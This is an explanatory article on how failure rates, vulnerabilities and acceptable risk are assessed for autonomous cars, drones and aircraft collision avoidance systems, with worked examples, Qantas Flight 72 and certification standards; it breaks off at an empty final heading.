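# Failure Rates and Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving and Flight

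## What a failure rate and a vulnerability are

Autonomous driving and flight systems use sensors, software and actuators to guide a vehicle with little or no human control. Examples include driverless taxis and delivery drones. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners is a borderline case, because a pilot still carries out its recommendations by hand. Engineers who build such a system have to find out how it can fail and how often it will. Vulnerabilities are conditions, or sequences of conditions, under which the system fails, even if those conditions have never occurred in service. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile, flight or encounter. A system can have a low failure rate and still have a glaring vulnerability, so engineers have to assess each separately.

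### From sensor to manoeuvre

Aircraft collision avoidance is a convenient example to follow from end to end. It works in the last minute or so before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which regulators require on large airliners today, and its successor, ACAS X. Engineers call the aircraft that carries the equipment the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder.

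The first step is sensing, in which the ownship sends a radio interrogation and the intruder's transponder replies with its altitude. The delay of the reply gives the range, and the strength and phase of the signal give a rough bearing. Tracking software then combines successive readings into an estimate of where the intruder is and how it is moving.

The planning stage, which aviation engineers call the threat logic, projects both flight paths forward and selects a manoeuvre if the aircraft would come too close. TCAS uses hand-written rules. It extends both paths in straight lines, compares a standard climb with a standard descent, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical room at the closest point. It then picks the weakest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives the required separation. ACAS X uses a table of penalties that its designers computed in advance, and selects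 the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. Both systems give the pilot an advisory, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster, and the pilot flies it. A driverless car has the same chain of sensing, planning and control, except that software also steers and brakes.

A disturbance is anything outside the system's control that varies from one test to the next. Disturbances enter at every link of this chain. Transponders round altitude to fixed steps, and bearing errors persist from one reading to the next. The intruder may turn or climb without warning, and the pilot may react late. The TCAS rules are based on a delay of five seconds, while the designers of ACAS X used a probability distribution over delays. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues argue in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems* that sensor noise and pilot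 variability make both the advisories and the resulting flight paths random, and that existing validation methods account for this randomness only to a limited extent. For a car, disturbances would include weather and the behaviour of other drivers.

Engineers need a disturbance model, a probability distribution over everything that varies, to say how likely each disturbance is. The model can be simple. *Uncertainty quantification on state-based conflict detection and resolution algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) treats the position and velocity errors of uncrewed aircraft as Gaussian noise centred on zero, so small errors are common, large ones are rare, and neither direction is favoured. Modelling the other aircraft takes more work. Katz and colleagues describe encounter models that researchers fitted to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States.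 One part of such a model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates each moment from the one before. The model has to preserve the links between variables, since aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster and two aircraft under the same controller do not move independently. When there is too little data to fit a model, as there may be for new kinds of aircraft, modellers rely on expert judgement, and any failure rate they compute depends partly on that judgement.

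Testing also needs a boundary, called the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system was designed for, such as roads or airspace, weather, speeds and time of day. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle confined to a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Under University of York guidance, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. In flight, the domain can be defined by numerical ranges. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines one for a neural-network system that issues turn advisories, using seven variables: range, bearing, relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory.

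### What counts as a failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a stated safety property, so failures can't be counted until a property is stated. For collision avoidance, the usual property is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. A violation is called a near mid-air collision. The property depends on both aircraft, so engineers cannot check it by examining the collision avoidance equipment alone.

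A near mid-air collision is usually harmless. Katz and colleagues estimate that the chance of one being an actual collision is below 0.1. A failure rate therefore means little without the severity of the event, or how much harm it does. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts events into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Catastrophic events involve multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

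The same document uses "failure" more narrowly, for a component that stops working as intended. Corso and colleagues use the term differently, and count a broken component as only one possible cause of failure.

Random hardware faults, such as a dead transponder or a leaking hydraulic line, are the familiar cause of failure. Each copy of the part fails at a different time, and service records show how often. A design fault is present in every copy from delivery and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The FAA calls such mistakes in requirements, design or implementation "errors". *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) reports several from stress tests of autonomous vehicles, including arrays too small for the sensor data and software that mishandled a clock running backwards.

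A system can also fail when every part works and the software does exactly what its designers wrote. Equipment that relies on transponder replies cannot detect a glider that has no transponder. The ACAS X table includes states in which the intruder is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent a collision, and in those states the lowest-cost action is to issue no advisory. Another example is the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed air traffic control instead of their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues count the mismatch between the logic's assumptions and the pilots' behaviour as one of the factors.

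Machine learning makes it harder to distinguish a design fault from a performance limit. Koopman and Wagner point out that the training data act as the system's requirements in practice. If a moderately rare case is missing from the data, one engineer may call the resulting failure a mistake in the requirements and another may call it a limit of the method. Either way, the failure's frequency depends on how often the case occurs on the road.

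### Three tasks of validation, on one encounter

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people often treat as one and call testing. The symbol **x** denotes a whole sequence of disturbances, and p(**x**) is its likelihood under the disturbance model.

- Falsification: find any **x** that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all the **x** that make the system fail, find the one with the largest p(**x**).
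- Failure probability estimation: find the total probability, under p, of all the **x** that make the system fail.

The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) illustrates failure rates and vulnerabilities with two aircraft on a collision course and a series of observation errors that misleads the controller. A simplified version with invented numbers can be solved by hand.

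The aircraft are approaching head-on, with the intruder 60 feet higher than the ownship. If neither maneuvers, they will have a near mid-air collision. The ownship has time to change its height by 100 feet. If it descends, the gap grows to 160 feet and the encounter ends safely. If it climbs, it passes 40 feet above the intruder, which is a failure. The controller averages three readings of the intruder's relative height, then orders a descent if the average is above zero and a climb otherwise. Each reading has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 30 feet, so the system fails whenever the three errors average −60 feet or less.

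Falsification is easy here. One reading 200 feet too low and two perfect readings are a counterexample, which proves that the controller is not safe against every possible error. This combination is extremely unlikely, however, because the bad reading is more than six standard deviations from the mean.

In the most likely failure, each of the three readings is 60 feet too low. Gaussian likelihood falls as the sum of the squared errors grows, and spreading the error evenly gives the smallest sum that still causes a failure. Under the model, this sequence is about eleven million times as likely as the single wild reading. An engineer who had seen only the wild reading might add a filter that rejects outliers, which would do nothing about three moderate errors in the same direction.

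The probability of failure depends on the average of three independent errors, which has a standard deviation of 30/√3, or about 17.3 feet. An average error of −60 feet is 3.46 standard deviations below zero, and the chance of an average that low or lower is about 0.00027, or 1 in 3,800 encounters. Engineers can't do this calculation by hand for a realistic simulation, so they use search algorithms for the first two tasks and specialised sampling methods for the third.

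The answer to the third task depends heavily on the disturbance model. If the errors persist, as real bearing errors do, all three readings have the same error. A single error of −60 feet is only two standard deviations from the mean, so the failure probability rises about 85-fold, to about 1 in 44, even though the controller is the same and the most likely failure is still three readings that are each 60 feet too low.

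### Constant rates

Converting a failure probability per encounter into a failure rate requires the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which failures can occur. If an aircraft has this encounter once per 10,000 flight hours, a failure probability of 1 in 3,800 gives one failure per 38 million flight hours.

The standard model treats such a rate as a constant, λ. It divides an operating time t into n short slices, each with a failure chance of λt/n, independent of the others. The chance of no failure in any slice is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices shrink. The number of failures in time t then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt.

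Koopman and Wagner apply the model to New York's medallion taxis. The fleet of 13,437 vehicles drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate has a 90% chance of driving 13.4 million miles without such a crash, a 37% chance of driving 134 million, and a 5% chance of driving 402 million. (How far a crash-free run can bound an unknown rate is a further statistical question.)

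Real failure rates are often far from constant. Components fail more often when they are new and when they wear out, so the FAA asks analysts to use the steady rate from the period in between. Software does not wear out, but an update can suddenly change its failure rate. Driving risk also varies with darkness and rain.

Failures also may not be independent, which is easy to miss because the average rate can stay the same. For example, a hypothetical fleet might average one failure every 100 days. If the failures are independent, the chance of a clean 100 days is 37%. If they arrive in batches of ten, each following a bad map update that occurs once in 1,000 days on average, the chance is 90%, so a clean record is much less reassuring. Koopman and Wagner call their test mileages optimistic, in part because they assume that failures arrive randomly and independently.

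### Miles, hours and flights

Jet transports have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues. With an assumed average flight of two hours at 450 miles per hour, the same rate takes these forms:

| Unit of exposure | Exposure per collision | Rate per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hour | 650 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Flight | 325 million | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
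| Mile | 293 billion | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |

The choice of unit can make a system look safer. Rates per mile favor fast aircraft, which cover more miles in each hour. Rates per hour favor long flights if the danger lies mostly in take-off and landing. The FAA normally computes an hourly figure by dividing the probability per flight by the average flight duration, but for events that can happen only in certain phases of flight, it divides by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. Suppose a landing fault has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, on an aircraft whose flights average six hours. Dividing by six hours gives 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, even though the time spent cruising doesn't make the landing safer. Dividing by one hour, as the FAA does for such faults, gives 6 × 10⁻⁸.

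### A low average with a certain failure inside it

Averaging over different kinds of operation hides more than averaging over time. According to Katz and colleagues, general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours in the United States. That is about 160 times the rate for jet transports, so a single rate for all of aviation would describe neither group.

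A system's operation can be divided into situations, where situation i arises rᵢ times per mile on average and the system fails with probability pᵢ when it does. The overall failure rate is the sum of rᵢ × pᵢ over all situations. A vulnerability is a situation with a high pᵢ, and if its rᵢ is small enough, it adds almost nothing to the overall rate.

A hypothetical driverless fleet crashes every time it meets an overturned lorry on an unlit motorway, which happens once every 500 million miles. Its serious crashes from all other causes happen once every 200 million miles. Together, these make one serious crash per 143 million miles, slightly better than the New York taxis. Despite this good record, the fleet would be certain to crash the next time it met such a lorry.

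Now the operator moves the fleet to a region where overturned lorries turn up every 5 million miles. The software and its vulnerability are unchanged, but the overall rate rises to one crash per 4.9 million miles, about 29 times the original rate. A saboteur who learned of the weakness could raise the frequency at will. The operator could remove unlit motorways from the operational design domain, which the University of York guidance allows when developers cannot show sufficient safety within the original conditions, but someone would have to know about the weakness first. Over 100 million test miles in the original region, the chance of never meeting an overturned lorry is exp(−0.2), or 82%.

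## Why engineers do not promise perfect safety

Engineers avoid promising perfect safety partly because a vehicle may have hidden weaknesses. If an operator's vehicles never encountered an overturned lorry in 100 million test miles, the operator would have no evidence of a weakness in handling one, but also no grounds for saying that no weakness existed. Engineers give several other reasons. Some show that a vehicle will sometimes fail however well its designers work, while others show only that nobody could know that it won't.

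### Braking distance and other people

A moving car can't stop instantly. If its software takes half a second to respond and its brakes then slow it by 8 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 18 metres to stop. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car will hit the child, even with perfect sensors and faultless software. Passing the van at 20 mph would prevent that collision. To stop for a child who steps out 3 metres ahead, the car would have to be travelling at less than 9 mph.

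Other drivers also prevent engineers from promising perfect safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. The paper then describes a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. It cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

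They propose a weaker promise, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which the car never causes an accident as long as other drivers stay within stated limits. For one car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time and must then brake by at least b. B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance that the front car covers.

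With both cars at 67 mph (30 metres per second), a response time of half a second, and illustrative values of a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 39 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car needs 50 metres and may crash if it keeps only 39. If designers assume that the front car might stop dead, B is infinite and the required gap grows to 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

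They also show that if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents, a state of affairs they call "utopia". The impossibility therefore comes from sharing the road with people who may break the assumptions, and it would matter much less for a driverless train on a fenced track. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the same argument and claims a guarantee only against causing a collision in the next one or two seconds. (How far proofs of this kind reach is a separate subject.)

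### Noisy sensors and the alarm threshold

Even if everyone else behaved well, the vehicle would still have to detect them. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that some radar pulses produce no return, every sensor has a limited range, and some objects are hidden behind others. The software therefore has to decide from incomplete evidence whether there is anything to brake for.

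A simple model shows the consequences of that decision. At each check, the software computes a hazard score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when there is no hazard or 6 when there is one. The table assumes a million checks, 100 of which involve a real hazard.

| Threshold | Chance of missing a hazard | Chance of a false alarm | Expected misses | Expected false alarms |
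|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13 | 1,350 |
| 1.5 | 0.0003% | 6.7% | 0.0003 | 66,800 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1.5 cuts misses about 400-fold, to roughly 3 in a million hazards. But because hazards are rare, it also adds about 490,000 false alarms for each miss it prevents. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, and there are 9,999 harmless checks for every hazard, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 3 + ln(9,999/k)/6. This threshold is 3 when a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and falls to 1.5 only when a miss is about 80 million times as bad.

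No threshold reduces the chance of a miss to zero, because a Gaussian curve never reaches zero. The only way to catch every hazard is to sound the alarm all the time. A better sensor moves the two curves apart, which reduces both misses and false alarms. With means 8 standard deviations apart and a threshold halfway between them, each has a chance of about 0.003%. Real scores seldom follow such simple curves, so developers usually set the threshold from data. Luo (2021) describes how they plot a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how detections and false alarms change together as the threshold moves. They then adjust the threshold until few hazards are missed. This shows that the miss rate is low on the data they have, but the extreme scores that cause misses are rare in that data.

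Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems face the same choice. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues write in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that designers cannot eliminate the risk of a near mid-air collision because of surveillance noise, delays in the pilot's response, and the need for an acceptable alert rate. Too many alerts are themselves a safety problem, because a pilot has to act on each one within seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation emphasises that crews must have confidence in TCAS, but acknowledges that it still sometimes generates alerts that are not critical to safety. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, report that some aviation organisations wanted fewer advisories, especially where crews or controllers might see them as unnecessary. According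 to Lee and colleagues, ACAS X should reduce both collision risk and unnecessary alerts. Better logic can reduce both, as a better sensor does in the model, but once the logic is fixed, designers still have to choose a threshold.

For a car, a false alarm means needless braking, often called phantom braking. Koopman and Widen list it among the ways an automated vehicle can endanger others without colliding with anything itself. In the highway example above, a driver 30 metres behind would be inside the 39-metre gap and might hit a car that braked hard for a shadow. Past some point, a more sensitive alarm would cause more crashes than it prevented.

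### Qantas Flight 72

Design faults can stay hidden through years of service. One in the Airbus A330 caused an accident on 7 October 2008. Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

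Three units on the aircraft supplied air data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The computers compared the three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a previously stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled an isolated spike, but not several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, because the next spike could arrive just as the stored value expired.

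On Flight 72, the first unit began to send spikes in all its measurements, and two minutes later the computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings with a pitch-down command that lasted less than two seconds. A milder command followed within three minutes. The investigators concluded that the unit's processor had probably been attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another, but they never established what triggered the fault.

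Airbus developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992 using peer reviews, a system safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of these exposed the flaw. The A330 and A340 fleet flew more than 28 million hours with only this one known case of the flaw affecting an aircraft's flight path. A single event gives only a rough rate, but at one per 28 million hours, a 10,000-hour test programme would have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of encountering it. Investigators know of only three occurrences of the data unit malfunction in over 128 million hours of unit operation, but one of them led to the pitch-downs. As with the overturned lorry, the trigger was very rare, but the chance of failure was high once it occurred.

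Airbus then removed the flaw. The revised algorithm has no 1.2-second memory, checks each source of angle-of-attack data for inconsistency or oscillation, and rejects a faulty source for the rest of the flight (ATSB, 2011). Hidden design faults like this one show that a system can pass careful review and have a long clean record yet still contain a serious flaw, which undermines a claim of perfection. They don't prove that every system must fail, since a program could in principle contain no such faults. Some researchers try to estimate the probability that a program has none.

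### Hazards that no list exhausts

The designers of a flight control computer know what its inputs are, but a car on a public road may meet things that nobody anticipated. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete, and another that hit the rear of an articulated bus because its software had tracked only the front half.

How much testing helps depends on whether failures come from a few common hazards or many rare ones. One car might fail once per 100,000 miles because of ten hazards, each of which turns up once per million miles. Ten million test miles would almost certainly reveal all ten. Another car might fail just as often because of 1,000 hazards, each of which turns up once per 100 million miles. The same testing would reveal only about 95 of them. Even if engineers fixed all 95 perfectly, the failure rate would improve only to about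 one per 110,000 miles.

Koopman and Widen call the second pattern heavy-tailed and warn that the usual approach of finding and fixing enough hazards before release may not work against it. They criticise ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, for assuming that developers can make a system acceptably safe by then. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, allows for considerable uncertainty at launch and requires developers to keep watching for new hazards in service. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that because the road is complex and random, developers cannot eliminate every failure, so they should find out which failures are most likely.

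Restricting the operational design domain reduces the number of situations the vehicle must handle, but the vehicle still has to detect when it has left that domain, which is where machine learning is weakest. Koopman and Widen suggest that if the training images include too few people in yellow clothing, the software may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It would then have no basis for detecting that anything unusual was happening.

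### When caution does harm

A vehicle that refused every risk could obstruct traffic, even though a developer could answer all of these arguments by building one. In the lane-change example from RSS, a car that moves over only when no other driver would have to adjust will wait a very long time in heavy traffic and block the people behind it.

Stopping a robotaxi isn't always safe either. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but vehicles that stop to avoid a crash can delay a fire engine. By stopping, the vehicles may have reduced their own risk of a collision but increased the risk to people waiting for help.

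One reason engineers do not promise perfect safety depends more on values than on physics. A company can avoid all collisions by keeping its cars parked, but its customers will still travel, and many will drive themselves.

### The cost of delay

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND tried to put a number on that cost in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the underlying model, which estimates annual road deaths in a future with automated vehicles and in one without them. In simplified form, the deaths in a year are

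M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a],

where M is the total miles driven, s is the share that automated vehicles drive, and h and a are the deaths per mile for conventional and automated vehicles. The user supplies assumptions about how each quantity changes, including how quickly people adopt the vehicles and whether owners can upgrade them.

Kalra and Groves's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes two scenarios. In one, Americans can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of miles faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across the 500 scenarios they examined, early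 introduction saved more lives in the near term in most cases and in the long term in all of them.

The first years contribute little to these totals. If cars that are 10% safer drive 10% of all miles, they prevent 1% of deaths, or about 370 of the 37,000 US road deaths in 2016. If cars that are 90% safer drive 80% of the miles, they prevent 72%. Most of the advantage of starting early comes from reaching that later stage sooner, and in the scenario the early cars become nearly perfect five years before the delayed ones go on sale. Kalra and Groves assume that wide use speeds up learning, which is plausible, but the gap would shrink if developers could improve their software as quickly with small fleets and simulation. The model is also explicitly not a forecast, and no such cars had gone on sale by the end of 2020.

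Kalra does not recommend release at the 10% mark. She thinks the right point is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a crash by even a fairly safe vehicle could provoke a backlash that halts the industry. She also notes that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety, which is a problem for any policy that depends on a 10% improvement. RAND discloses that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and says that he had no influence on the work.

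### Consent and the distribution of risk

The RAND comparison does not consider whose lives are saved or lost. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats the harm done by delay as perhaps the strongest argument against letting ethical research slow automation down, but replies that a fall in total deaths may still be wrong if one group becomes safer at another's expense. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve total road deaths, an enormous success on a simple count, while doubling pedestrian deaths. If there were 40,000 deaths to begin with, including 7,000 pedestrians (invented figures), the new total would be 20,000, including 14,000 pedestrians. Everyone else's deaths would fall from 33,000 to 6,000.

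*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a person's exposure to risk should depend on how vulnerable they are, whether they accept the risk voluntarily, and whether they have consented. A pedestrian at a crossing has no car body for protection and, unlike the buyer of an automated car, neither chose the car nor enjoys the ride. Consent can't be the only test, since pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and strictly requiring it would ban ordinary traffic. Lack of consent is a much stronger objection when the new technology makes particular people worse off than before. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the fire department's 74 incidents occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco.

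Designers can change how risk is distributed among road users. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that recent motion planners minimise the automated vehicle's own risk, which can increase the risk to others. A planner that balanced the risks of all road users reduced overall traffic risk the most, but slightly increased the risk to the vehicle itself. Koopman and Widen would go further and define acceptable safety as a set of constraints. These would include low total harm and could include a limit on harm to a particular group, so a developer could not justify additional pedestrian deaths by saving more passengers.

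### Zero as a goal

Vision Zero, the road safety policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, is based on the ethical premise that no number of deaths or serious injuries in road traffic is acceptable. People will make mistakes, so designers of roads and vehicles have a duty to keep those mistakes from being fatal, for example by putting barriers between opposing lanes.

This seriously challenges some of the arguments above. The child behind the van was impossible to save only because the car was going 30 mph, and somebody chose that speed limit. A goal of zero deaths gives the city a reason to lower the limit to 20 mph or move the parking spaces. If the goal is instead an acceptable death rate, everyone has an excuse to stop improving once they reach it.

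Vision Zero does not require crash-free vehicles. RAND's *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar ambition for the United States, with no road deaths in 2050. Its executive summary combines widespread automation with roads that slow traffic in dangerous places and better trauma care for the crashes that still occur. Together, these measures are supposed to prevent deaths that none of them could rule out alone.

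People can therefore aim for perfect safety without claiming to have achieved it, because they should claim only what they have evidence for. The two would conflict if regulators required proof of zero risk before allowing autonomous vehicles into use, because no vehicle could provide it and human drivers would go on causing deaths in the meantime. Regulators do use numerical targets, but meeting one need not end the effort to improve safety. The ATSB classed the Flight 72 upset as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm even though the ATSB found that one such event in 28 million hours was within the probability the certification rules allowed. The ATSB then said that passengers could be confident that the same type of accident would not happen again, but it made no such promise about every other way an A330 might fail.

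## How acceptable failure rates are set for aircraft and cars

The certification rules that applied to Flight 72 allow a hazardous failure about once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. British regulators worked out this scale for Concorde in the 1960s, and airliner designers still use it. Cars have no equally settled scale. Regulators instead compare driverless cars with human drivers, but they have had trouble deciding which human driver to use for the comparison.

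### One in a billion

The FAA's guidance for large aircraft explains how the British Civil Aviation Authority reached the figure.

1. The authority put the chance of a severe accident, from any cause, at about one per million flight hours (10⁻⁶ per hour).
2. It estimated that about a tenth of those accidents resulted from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. Accidents of that kind should therefore happen less than once per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷).
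3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check them against 10⁻⁷ proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours (10⁻⁹).

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control. Different combinations of broken parts may produce the same failure condition. The FAA adopted the scheme for setting acceptable failure rates in 1982 and has kept the values since.

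The figure of 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the total risk would be three times what the authority intended. Even with 100, the permitted risk is higher than the FAA's wording suggests. The FAA calls a permissible catastrophic condition "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a single condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring. If all 100 were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life would be nine.

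In practice most conditions should fall well below the limit, and the FAA does not treat the numbers as accident-rate goals. A manufacturer whose calculation comes out at 10⁻⁹ still fails if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The full scale ties the permitted probability to the severity of the effect:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Probability per flight hour |
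|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

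The limits are approximate because data on component failures are imprecise. In the two most severe classes, a calculated probability up to three times the limit may still count as meeting it.

### The rule against single failures

Designers must assume that any single component will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the rules with one extremely reliable part. This makes the claimed failure rates easier to believe, because an airline's records can show that a part fails once in 30,000 hours, while nobody can readily check a claim of once in a billion. If two independent units each fail once in 30,000 hours, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is about one in a billion.

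The calculation depends on whether the failures are independent. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the failures of two computers with the same design error may count as one. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would rule them out, but the manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to justify the exception.

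A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup pump fails silently once per 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours. Just before a check, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has already failed. To keep the combined probability at one in a billion, the main pump must fail no more than once per million hours. If mechanics checked the backup every 1,000 hours, the main pump would have to be ten times as reliable. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule behind the current guidance, introduced explicit limits on such pairs of failures. Before then, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe.

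### Why software has a level and no failure rate

Engineers cannot treat software this way because its failures come from design faults, not wear. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022) notes that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Exhaustive testing would make such a rate unnecessary, but the FAA acknowledges that it may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can list all their possible states.

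DO-178C, the aviation industry's development assurance standard for airborne software, has five levels based on what would happen if the software failed. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a requirement. At higher levels, someone other than the author must verify more of the work.

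Testing also becomes stricter from Level C to Level A. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers only if the wheels are spinning and the aircraft is below 10 feet. At Level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make the decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

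DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that reaches a given level. When a manufacturer calculates that a condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the calculation therefore covers broken parts and other random events, but not an undiscovered mistake in an algorithm, like the one on Flight 72. An FAA report on the reasoning implicit in DO-178C found that the standard relies heavily on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it starts from. If a requirement is wrong, developers can follow every step and still produce software that meets the requirement but behaves wrongly.

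The method works even less well for neural networks. A network's code contains few explicit decisions because its behaviour depends on learned numbers, so a handful of tests might execute every line while revealing almost nothing about how the network responds to unusual inputs.

### Drones and the people below

The airliner scale mainly concerns people on board. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to extend the scale's 10⁻⁹ limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. A delivery drone carries no people, so a failure would mainly endanger those on the ground or in other aircraft.

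Many authorities assess drones with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation regulators. Its target is about one death on the ground per million flight hours, so the acceptable crash rate depends on how many people live below the flight path. Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 100 square metres. In a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.1 people on average, so the acceptable rate is one crash per 100,000 flight hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it is one crash per 1,000 hours.

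Operators normally look up two risk classes instead of doing this calculation themselves. The ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its speed and the population density, and the air risk class depends on the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two classes determine which of six assurance levels applies, and each level has its own requirements for design, maintenance and training.

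### Measuring cars against people

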